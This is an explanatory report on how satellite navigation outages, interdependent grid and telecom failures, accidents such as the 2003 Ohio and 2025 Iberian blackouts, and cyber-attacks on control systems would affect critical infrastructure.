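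Ports account for much of the remaining difference between the UK and US estimates. The UK loss in shipping and ports is over 4 percent of daily GDP, compared with less than 1 percent in the United States. Some of that difference may be real, since Britain is an island with a large import trade, and some comes from the assumption that its cranes have no fallback. Outage length has the opposite effect, making the UK estimate lower relative to the US one. Most telecom clocks would drift too far within thirty days without a satellite signal, so a month-long outage in Britain would add telecom losses that the UK figures don't include.

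None of these totals includes the cost of a blackout. O'Connor and colleagues expected the American grid to lose $275 million over the month, mostly because of poorer monitoring. London Economics thought Britain's National Grid would probably have to send staff to run equipment by hand, but could not say how likely a failure would be.

### The comparison with Texas

Some advocates of backup systems think the published figures are far too low. Parolini (2026), in *The Hidden Load-Bearer*, compares them with the cost of the Texas power grid failure in February 2021, which he puts at $195 billion in a week. He argues that the Texas failure disrupted one service in one state, whereas a GPS outage would weaken telecommunications, finance, transport and energy across the country. He estimates the loss at $10 billion to $20 billion a day. He also cites Dana Goward of the Resilient Navigation and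 Timing Foundation, who doubts that losing a technology on which 14 of 16 critical sectors depend would cost less than 1.7 percent of daily GDP.

The Texas figure cannot support that conclusion. It works out at $28 billion a day, but the whole Texan economy produced only about $5.5 billion a day in 2021. Most of the $195 billion must therefore be something other than lost output, such as damage from pipes that froze and burst in unheated buildings. A GPS outage would not cause that damage, because the heating would stay on. Goward's objection has a similar weakness, because a sector can count among the 14 even if it depends on GPS for something minor, such as finding a water company's buried valves.

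Parolini's range is an extrapolation with no model behind it, but the lower end is not absurd. Scaling the UK study's losses to US GDP gives about $11 billion a day, or just under $4 billion if only lost output is counted. The smaller figure is the better rough estimate of how much less the country would produce, though it assumes American ports are as vulnerable as British ones.

His better argument is that adding up costs one industry at a time misses the effects industries have on each other. Whatever causes the outage may also do other damage. Greg Sadlier of London Economics said in Inside GNSS's *Answering the Call for a GNSS Back-up* that space weather severe enough to stop satellite navigation could also interrupt the power supply and other satellite services.

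### How one failure causes another

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), sorted the connections between services into four kinds:

- Physical: one service needs what another produces, as a water pump needs electricity.
- Cyber: a service needs information, such as a command from a control room or the time from a satellite.
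- Geographic: two services share a place, so that one flood can ruin a telephone exchange and the substation next door.
- Logical: the connection runs through something else, usually people's decisions. The British drivers whose wrong turns delay ambulances are an example.

The classification helps an analyst look for connections, but it doesn't show how far a failure would travel along them. Physicists have tried to work that out with networks of points, called nodes, joined by links. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two such networks, one of which could represent power stations and the other the computers that control them. Each node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. A node also fails if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network.

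Suppose some accident destroys part of the first network. The partners of the dead nodes die, which cuts other nodes in the second network off from their main cluster. Those nodes fail and take their own partners in the first network with them, and so on until no more nodes drop out. For randomly linked networks with an average of k links per node, the share W of all nodes still working at the end satisfies

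one network alone: W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))

two dependent networks: W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))²

where p is the share that survived the original accident. The term e^(−kW) is the chance that a node has no link into the working cluster. The square appears in the second equation because a node now has to be connected in both networks.

Because of that square, two dependent networks can collapse suddenly, while a single network fails gradually. With four links per node, a single network that keeps 60 percent of its nodes after the accident ends up with 53 percent working. Larger accidents reduce that share smoothly, to zero when only 25 percent survive. Two dependent networks that keep 65 percent of their nodes end up with 46 percent working, but if they keep 60 percent, the cascade continues until nothing works. At the threshold of 61.4 percent, almost a third of the nodes still work, and a slightly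 larger accident brings them all down.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make a single network resistant to random failures, help less when networks depend on each other. A hub can fail when a poorly connected node it depends on in the other network fails.

The model shows that dependence between networks can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse, but these percentages describe an invented pair of networks and can't be used to predict when a real grid would collapse. No node in the model has a battery, nothing is repaired, and a town cut off from the main network counts as failed even if it has its own power station.

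### When coupling helps

When a power line fails, its power moves at once to other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The model leaves this out because it assumes that failures spread from neighbour to neighbour. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014; final version 2017) therefore calculates the power flows. It uses a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, paired with a communication network made by copying the grid and moving a tenth of the link ends at random.

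The researchers disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random and let overloaded lines disconnect. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collected readings from every place it could still reach and calculated the smallest cuts in generation and consumption that would relieve the overloads. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, varying the share of grid nodes that had a communication link.

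The result depended on what happened to communications in a power cut. If the communication nodes had reliable batteries, more links made the grid more robust, because the control centre could stop a cascade early. This was still true when communication nodes failed in proportion to the local loss of power. More links did harm only when the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and consumers at the same place. Korkali and colleagues call that case extreme and contrary to the industry's design standards. When they ran a version of Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same grid, the grid did best with no coupling.

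The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction. Coupling weakens the system if a power station stops when its control link fails, but strengthens it if the station keeps running. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), moderate interconnection between two networks based on real power grids cut the chance of a large cascade by 70 percent, because each could absorb some of the other's extra load. Beyond a certain point, more interconnection made large cascades more likely again.

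Korkali and colleagues used a real grid's layout, but their simplified equations become inaccurate in very large cascades, so the direction of their result is more reliable than its size. They also assume that the control centre always sends the best available command. They mention cyber-attacks as a risk of automation but do not simulate one. An intruder who controlled that centre could use every extra link to do harm.

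### Restarting a dead grid

Power stations and their control computers can also depend on each other, as in an example from *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a separate paper from the one by Buldyrev and colleagues with the same title. In the example, one failed power station disables control servers, and the loss of those servers shuts down more stations until over half the system is down. Operators face this mutual dependence again when they try to restart the system.

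A large power station needs electricity to run its cooling pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. Grid operators therefore arrange for a few stations, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a diesel generator, to start without outside electricity, which engineers call a black start. The first station energises a line to a larger one, which uses that power to start up. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would lower the frequency and make the generators disconnect again. Several separate powered areas, called islands, grow this way, and operators join them once their voltages are synchronised.

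At each stage, someone has to know whether a distant breaker is open or closed, and then open or close it remotely. The readings and commands travel over telecom equipment that has been running on batteries or diesel since the blackout began. If that equipment stops before power is restored, crews have to drive to each substation.

As an invented example, suppose ten substations need switching in sequence, and each takes one hour by remote control or two hours with a crew. If the telecom batteries last 12 hours, the job takes ten hours. If they last six, the operators switch six substations remotely and crews need eight hours for the other four, so the job takes 14 hours. If they last three, the job takes 17 hours, and by then the batteries at other sites may be running out.

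In this example, the circular dependence between power and telecoms delays recovery but doesn't prevent it, because people can still work the breakers by hand. Recovery could stop altogether if there were too few crews, or if they couldn't find out which breaker to close next. Operators can shorten the delay by reconnecting telecom sites early, since each site that regains power makes the next step easier. A private radio network with its own long-lasting power supply removes much of the problem.

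### Harvests without industry

If the whole world lost electricity for months, food would become the main concern. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimated how a global loss of electricity and industry would affect yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat. It used a statistical model of how yields vary with inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation, and then removed those inputs. In its scenario, farmers ration existing stocks in the first year. Once these run out, global yields fall by roughly a third to a half. The losses are heaviest where farming is most industrial, as in much of Europe and the Americas, and lighter in most of Africa, where many farmers already use few of these inputs.

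This event is far more extreme than the one behind the American planting-season figure, in which farmers lose GPS guidance but still have fuel and fertiliser. The estimate extrapolates from present-day data to conditions no modern farming system has experienced. The food supply also depends on more than yield. Without power and fuel, much of the harvest might never reach a mill or a city, though farmers might make up some of the loss by changing crops or planting more land. Moersdorf and colleagues assume the collapse happens and calculate its effect on crops, so their result doesn't show how likely it is.

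## What accidental failures have shown

Accidental failures have tested some of the backups that the cost estimates rely on. None lasted as long as the modelled outages, but they show how quickly people notice a fault, which backups work and how long repairs take.

### A 13-microsecond error

On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite, SVN 23. *26 January 2016 GPS Event*, a case study by the timing company Chronos Technology, puts the retirement at 22:00 UTC. Within an hour and a half, other satellites were broadcasting wrong timing data. In a statement reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016), the Air Force blamed ground software and linked the fault to the satellite's removal.

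GPS runs on its own time, which has no leap seconds. Each satellite therefore also broadcasts the numbers that a receiver needs to convert GPS time to UTC:

offset = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (time now − reference time)

GPS satellites broadcast a small correction, A₀, and the rate at which it changes, A₁, which receivers use to convert GPS time to UTC. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January 2016*, found that 15 satellites had sent an A₀ of −13.7 microseconds, when it should have been a few billionths of a second. Receivers that applied the whole formula multiplied A₁ by the 625 days since the reference time in May 2014, and their UTC was 13.0 microseconds out. Those that ignored A₁ were 13.7 microseconds out. Positions and GPS time itself stayed correct.

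Users noticed the problem before the operators did. The Air Force confirmed it at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after the first bad broadcast, and corrected the last satellite at 13:11.

On a 60-hertz grid, the error shifts the measured angle of the voltage wave by

360° × 60 × 0.000013 = 0.28°

This error is about half of the 0.573 degrees that the phasor standard allows, so a good instrument would have stayed within its limit. The effect on fault location would have been greater. If the clock at only one end of a line had accepted the bad numbers, the estimated position of a fault would have moved by almost two kilometres.

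The error was also nearly nine times the 1.5-microsecond limit for many mobile networks. Yet mobile service did not collapse, probably because a base station that used GPS time without converting it to UTC would have had no error, and stations that all made the same error would still have agreed with each other. SpaceNews reports hours of trouble with police and emergency communications equipment in parts of North America, and anomalies on power grids. Kovach and colleagues conclude that most GPS users saw no effect, although "a small but very high-value community" did.

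Many receivers avoided the error with a simple date check. The GPS specification requires a reference time about three days ahead, but the one in the faulty data was almost two years old. Kovach and colleagues calculated that a receiver anywhere on Earth could always get at least one correct set of numbers, so receivers that rejected the old set could still use a correct one. Chronos Technology (2016) found that the error did not affect eLoran, a ground-based radio system.

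Even a planned time adjustment can cause clock errors. Dagle (2016) told grid engineers in *An update on recent GPS timing issues* that some satellite-synchronised clocks had been prone to error at the leap second of June 2015.

### A week without Galileo

In July 2019 the European Galileo system stopped providing usable navigation and timing for about a week. Its satellites were working, but according to the agency statement in the RNT Foundation's *Galileo is Back*, equipment on the ground had malfunctioned and corrupted the time and orbit predictions that the satellites broadcast. Galileo has two control centres, in Italy and Germany, but the disruption affected both, according to DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre that hosts the second. Engineers needed several days to work out how the faults depended on each other.

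Galileo's operators published a warning on 11 July, and service resumed on 18 July. Few people outside the industry had reason to notice, because their receivers also used GPS. The European GNSS Service Centre said during the outage that the system was still in a pilot phase and that its search and rescue service was working normally.

However, using two constellations was not always an advantage. Spatial Source reports that researchers in Turin found position errors of up to 500 metres when they combined GPS with the faulty Galileo signals, so a receiver using GPS alone would have been more accurate.

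The outage may not have broken Galileo's published terms of service, which allowed 6.9 days of interruption in any 30, according to *The July Galileo Outage*. GPS had a similar allowance in 2016. Kovach and colleagues calculated that a receiver could get bad UTC for 36 hours in a month before GPS missed its accuracy standard, and the January error lasted less than 14 hours. A company that plans its backup clocks around such standards therefore has to prepare for days without a good signal.

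An independent inquiry later made ten recommendations. According to Agence Europe's *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*, they covered management as well as technology, and included giving more autonomy to the agency that ran the service.

### Tractors in a solar storm

The strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades reached Earth on 10 May 2024, when many American farmers were planting maize. Forecasters had warned of it.

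A tractor that steers itself to within a few centimetres relies on a fixed receiver nearby, called a base station. The base station's exact position is known, so it can calculate the error in the satellite signals and send corrections to the tractor. The upper atmosphere delays the signals, and the corrections work only if the delay is much the same for both receivers. During the storm, the delay changed quickly from place to place, so the corrections became wrong.

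Drivers noticed at once because their machines swerved off course. They could steer by hand or wait, and many waited until the storm eased over the weekend. According to the news site 404 Media, a John Deere dealer in the Midwest warned customers that rows planted during the storm might not be where the guidance system had recorded them, so a tractor returning months later to spray could follow the wrong lines.

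*A Severe Geomagnetic Storm's Extensive Disruption of GPS* (Crowe, 2026) summarises a journal study of another storm, in November 2025. The storm caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres, including in mid-latitude regions that are normally calm. American maize rows are usually 76 centimetres apart, so an error of that size could put a GPS-guided tractor off by 13 rows.

Neither storm provides much evidence about the $15.1 billion that O'Connor and colleagues estimated for a month without GPS in the planting season, because a farmer who loses two days can usually catch up.

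### Starlink and the satellite failures of 2026

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had more than six million users in about 140 countries when it failed on 24 July 2025. Traffic fell to 16 percent of normal, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in Malik's *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that service mostly returned after two and a half hours and that the company blamed internal software that runs its core network. Having thousands of satellites did not prevent the outage because they all depended on the same software. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis*, based on network measurements, describes terminals reconnecting gradually, with no clear regional pattern.

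Users noticed immediately, and what they lost depended on whether they had another connection. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said Starlink was down along the entire front, according to Reuters' *SpaceX probes for cause of Starlink's global satellite network outage*. Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* reports that in another outage, in August 2025, the US Navy lost contact with 24 uncrewed boats off California for almost an hour.

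The largest accidental satellite failure on record from 2026 happened on 29 January, when ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach reported false positions or lost GPS altogether. One container ship appeared to be moving at more than 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026) write in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that the disturbance lasted about an hour and covered more than 100 miles. The local harbour safety committee later recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. The night was clear, and every affected ship reached port safely.

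A longer disruption in October 2026 was deliberate. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that connections in Ukraine failed on equipment moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, which cut off drones. Normal service returned after about ten days. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX had throttled the service but denied responsibility for the restrictions on its military version. Ukrainian troops had no control over this decision or over the software fault a year earlier.

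### The alarm that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. The official US-Canadian task force traced it to northern Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the power company FirstEnergy had stopped at 14:14. The screens stayed on, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

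The server running the alarms failed at 14:41. A backup took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the server but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. Three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected between 15:05 and 15:41. Neighbouring companies telephoned about problems that the operators could not see on their own system, and the operators took about an hour and a half to realise that the system was faulty.

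At 16:05 a protective relay registered an overload on a fourth line as a short circuit and disconnected the line. The power moved to other lines, their relays disconnected them too, and the blackout reached its full extent within about eight minutes. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented it. The region lost more than 61,000 megawatts. Some American customers waited up to four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

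### One faulty update

In 2003, the effects of one company's software fault spread through power lines. On 19 July 2024, a fault hit thousands of organisations at once because they all had the same supplier, the American security company CrowdStrike. It had sent out an update that made its software look for 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing input, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

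CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some American emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. Staff used paper and telephones where they could. After ten days, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its usual connections were back.

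There was no known blackout or loss of water supply, probably because pump controllers and protective relays rarely run Windows. A faulty update to the controllers themselves would be more likely to cause such outages.

### Spain and Portugal go dark

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes, mostly related to voltage.

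A high-voltage line tends to raise its own voltage when it carries little power. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth along the line without delivering energy. That morning the Spanish grid could not absorb enough reactive power when it needed to. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had also calmed earlier swings on the grid with measures that raised the voltage, though not beyond its limit.

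Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. That left only 5 kilovolts below 440, which is 10 percent above the nominal voltage. The collapse then took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
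| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected to protect itself stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those still running. The panel found that many of these protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse because it is designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise their voltage further. Operators had connected about 58 percent of the capacity of the shunt reactors, which lower voltage, and did not have time to switch in the rest by hand. Disconnecting the lines to France did help keep the rest of Europe's grid almost undisturbed.

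Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing pointed to a cyber-attack and that Spain's growing use of renewable energy was not to blame, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The panel's findings only partly support the second claim, because the way renewable plants controlled voltage contributed to the blackout. Their owners can change this without giving up wind or solar power.

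*Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, describes how operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts to restart power stations without outside electricity failed and some lines kept disconnecting, but by 15:30 Spain had power in eight separate sections of its grid. Portugal's transmission network was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that 99.95 percent of demand had been restored by 07:00.

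### What recurs

| Failure | How people found out | What held | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio alarms, 2003 | Phone calls from outside; about 90 minutes to accept the fault | Grids beyond the affected region | Up to four days in the US |
| GPS, 2016 | User reports; over 8 hours to confirm | Receivers that checked the date | About 14 hours |
| Galileo, 2019 | Notice from operators | GPS | About a week |
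| Solar storm, 2024 | Forecast, then tractors off line | Waiting or steering by hand | About two days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Computers crashed | Paper, telephones and unaffected computers | Up to ten days for most |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | Voltage swings beforehand, then darkness | The rest of Europe's grid; black start | 12 to 16 hours |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Connections dropped | Other links, where users had them | 2.5 hours |

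The faults that took longest to notice left equipment apparently working. When an alarm program stops, operators see no alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong, and a clock that is off by 13 microseconds still shows a plausible time. In Ohio and in the GPS case, the warning came from people who could compare what they saw with another source. An AI that monitored a grid only through the same faulty sensors or alarm system could not make that comparison.

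Several backups, including the second alarm server in Ohio and Galileo's second control centre, failed because they shared the fault they were meant to cover. GPS could replace Galileo because different people ran it with different equipment. If many utilities relied on one company's AI model, a bad update could reach all of them on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's did. They would then need a way to operate without the model.

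The Ohio operators had more than an hour to act but lacked information. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the lines to France, too little time for a person to consider and approve a proposed action. The panel recommended that grid operators update their automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes. This supports faster automatic control, but not necessarily AI. A switch that connects a shunt reactor at a set voltage could act within seconds, using a rule that any engineer can check.

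### Failures nobody writes up

Investigators write long reports about blackouts and very few about faults that a backup handled. Nobody knows how many receivers rejected the bad GPS data in 2016, or how many water pumps kept running on local control while a supervisory system was down. The cases above therefore make fallbacks look less reliable than they are. A case in which a fallback worked can also make it look too reliable, because a ship that got through an hour of false positions on a clear night might not have done so in fog.

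Official categories can also miss serious failures. The incident chapter reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, so the chapter lists no overvoltage violation there, even though this was Europe's first overvoltage blackout. If the grid had recovered, the official scale would not have recorded the high voltage at all. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the panel acknowledged missing records.

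The main gap in the evidence from satellite failures is the effect of a long outage. GLONASS, the Russian system, broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours in 2014, and Galileo failed for six hours in December 2020, according to SpaceNews. Galileo also failed for a week in 2019, but GPS worked throughout. No accident has yet disabled every navigation constellation worldwide for even a day, so the 30-day outage in the American cost study can't be checked against a real one.

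## What attacks on control systems and satellite links have shown

Most attacks so far have done much less harm than accidents, even though attackers can choose their moment and go after the backups as well. The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people, some of them for days. The best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in 2015, cut off about 230,000 customers for up to six hours.

The harm from an attack depends largely on how far the intruders get. Some reach only the screens and links that operators use to monitor their equipment. Others stop or reprogram the controllers, and a few make the equipment do something harmful, such as overfill a tank. Very few have caused physical damage that took months to repair.

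### Losing sight of the equipment

In February 2020, CISA described a case in which ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, spread from an American gas company's offices into its control network and locked the operators' screens. The ransomware never reached the controllers, and the company never lost control of the pipeline, but it shut the line for about two days because staff could not see what was happening in it. Hammer, a Substack writer who works from official documents, compares this with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which hit only business computers. Colonial closed its fuel pipeline as a precaution, and panic buying then emptied filling stations across the south-eastern United States.

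An attack on the KA-SAT satellite network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The network's owner, Viasat, shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their satellite link but kept generating, because each turbine has its own controller to angle the blades and stop the rotor in a storm. A company can leave a turbine unmonitored for longer than a gas pipeline, where an undetected leak can kill people.

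Attackers cut similar links at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, says they damaged the devices that connect each site to the regional grid operator. The operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating power. At two sites the attackers also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, though the grid would have stayed stable that day even if all the affected farms had stopped.

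### Stopping or rewriting controllers

In November 2023 a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked." Operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, 34 of them at water and sewage utilities, and blamed a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

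The visible damage was a defaced screen. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the attackers had also replaced the controllers' programs with their own, and investigators still find that code.

The FBI and other agencies issued this advisory in April 2026 in response to a new campaign of attacks, and updated it on 22 July. Attackers had changed controller programs and falsified operators' displays at water, energy and local government sites. At one site, the altered program kept doing its normal work but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some changes deliberately disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio also lost their alarms in 2003, but that was an accident.

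The advisory records operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no disaster. It also shows that keeping shutdown logic in the same controller as the ordinary program is a weakness, because an intruder who can rewrite the program can also delete the shutdown logic. A float switch wired to the motor does not have this problem. The agencies also told owners of Rockwell controllers to turn a physical switch to its "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program.

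On the same day as the attacks on the wind farms, intruders stopped the controllers at a smaller Polish heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the steam turbine and process water treatment shut down at about seven in the morning. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, starting while the intruders were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

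The intruders had entered through a private mobile data network that connects energy sites to the grid operator. Many owners trust such networks because they are separate from the internet. CERT Polska found that devices on this network could reach each other freely, and it advises owners to trust a private network no more than the internet unless they can verify its security.

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, about 3 percent of the state's nearly one thousand. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the town of Braham's treatment plant went offline and the town asked residents to use less water. The outage lasted a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers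 and several sewage lift stations, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that staff in these towns kept water and sewage services running by hand.

The figure of 30 overstates the disruption. State officials told Fortune (2026) that they counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water.

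### Making the process do harm

The earliest well-documented case took place in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. The council had refused a job to a man who had helped install its sewage control system, and he then sent false radio commands to its pumping stations over about two months. Some 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. Engineers first looked for faults in the new equipment and took weeks to establish that someone was interfering. A court sentenced the man to two years in prison.

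On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three regional power companies in Ukraine. The companies stopped using their supervisory systems and sent crews to close the breakers by hand, restoring power in one to six hours. Repairing the control systems took far longer because the attackers had also destroyed communications equipment in the substations, and the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months. Their crews were used to manual work, so a more automated company with fewer field staff might have taken longer to restore power.

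A year later, an attack on a single substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Dragos, an American industrial security company, later argued that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays so that equipment would be vulnerable when engineers restored the supply, but this part of the attack failed. Mandiant, another security company, reported that hackers caused a further power cut in October 2022. It coincided with missile strikes on the grid, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

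Attacks on water systems have mostly caused smaller physical effects. In January 2024 intruders made a storage tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes before the town took manual control. The effects were wider in the summer of 2026, when the FBI and EPA said that utilities in at least seven American states had reported incidents since 27 July, some of which degraded water operations. Mondaq's summary of the federal notices lists flooding, loss of pressure and advice to boil water. Pressure matters for health because it keeps untreated groundwater from seeping in through cracks in the pipes. Paganini (2026), in *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*, put the number of affected states at 12 by late August.

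A small British power plant also shut down for four days in July 2026 after a cyber-attack. The government told The Irish Times (2026) that the wider energy system was never at risk. It is not clear from public accounts whether the intruders stopped the plant, as with the Polish turbine, or its owner shut it down as a precaution, as with the Gulf-coast fuel pipeline.

### Lasting damage

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, remains the clearest case of lasting damage. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, knew the plant's equipment and layout in detail. In 2014 Germany's information security agency reported that intruders had caused massive damage at a steel mill where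 a blast furnace could not be shut down properly, but it never named the mill.

In 2017, attackers broke into the computer systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant and reached its separate safety system. An error in their software apparently triggered that system, which shut the plant down safely. Investigators looking into the shutdown then discovered the intrusion. If the software had worked, the plant could have kept running without its last protection.

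The Polish attacks damaged some control devices beyond repair, although nobody lost electricity, according to SecurityWeek. An owner can replace a controller in days if a spare is in stock, but a large transformer or turbine can take a year or more to replace. No publicly confirmed cyber-attack has destroyed either on a public grid.

### Jamming and spoofing on record

Interference with satellite navigation is far more common than attacks on controllers. It has become routine around the Baltic Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and governments there trace much of it to Russian transmitters. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference from aircraft in about the first eight months of 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. In spring 2024 the airline Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month because landing there depended on GPS, and resumed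 once the airport had a procedure that used radio beacons on the ground.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, GPS interference affected nearly 1,000 ships a day in the Gulf, according to the maritime data company Windward. Tracking maps showed some of them on land. Two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. Many observers suspected the interference, but the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement. A crew with radar and a clear view can manage without GPS, so a false position alone seldom explains a collision.

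Neither region has had a publicly known blackout or collapse of mobile service as a result. Geometry is part of the reason. Radio signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits the reach of a jammer at ground level to about

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × √(height of the receiver in metres)

An airliner at 10,000 metres can pick up the jammer's signal from 410 kilometres away, but an antenna on a 30-metre mast can pick it up only from about 22 kilometres. Clocks that can keep time without a satellite signal can also bridge short interruptions. The Baltic and Gulf records therefore provide plenty of evidence about ships and aircraft, but little about how a power grid or phone network would cope with a strong jammer nearby for several days.

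### Why getting in is easier than doing harm

Hammer finds that every confirmed incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility began with an ordinary weakness, such as a factory-set password, a shared login or remote access left open. At the Polish farms, too, remote access needed only a password, and many devices still had the factory-set one. Small utilities often have no security specialist, as the security company Tenable points out in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). AI is making such weaknesses easier to exploit, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

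To cause harm, attackers usually need to know the particular plant. The Maroochy attacker had worked on the system he attacked, and the makers of Stuxnet had studied their target closely. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant explored its network for a week but still failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they had not learned enough about the drives. Stopping a controller is much simpler than making it run a process dangerously while the operators' screens look normal.

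This barrier may be getting lower. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites Dragos's finding that several groups now study how control loops work, whereas intruders once mainly mapped networks. Dragos sells protection against such groups, but the FBI's advisory is consistent with its finding, since the attackers it describes copied controllers' project files before altering them. Those files show how a specific site works, which a manufacturer's manual doesn't cover.

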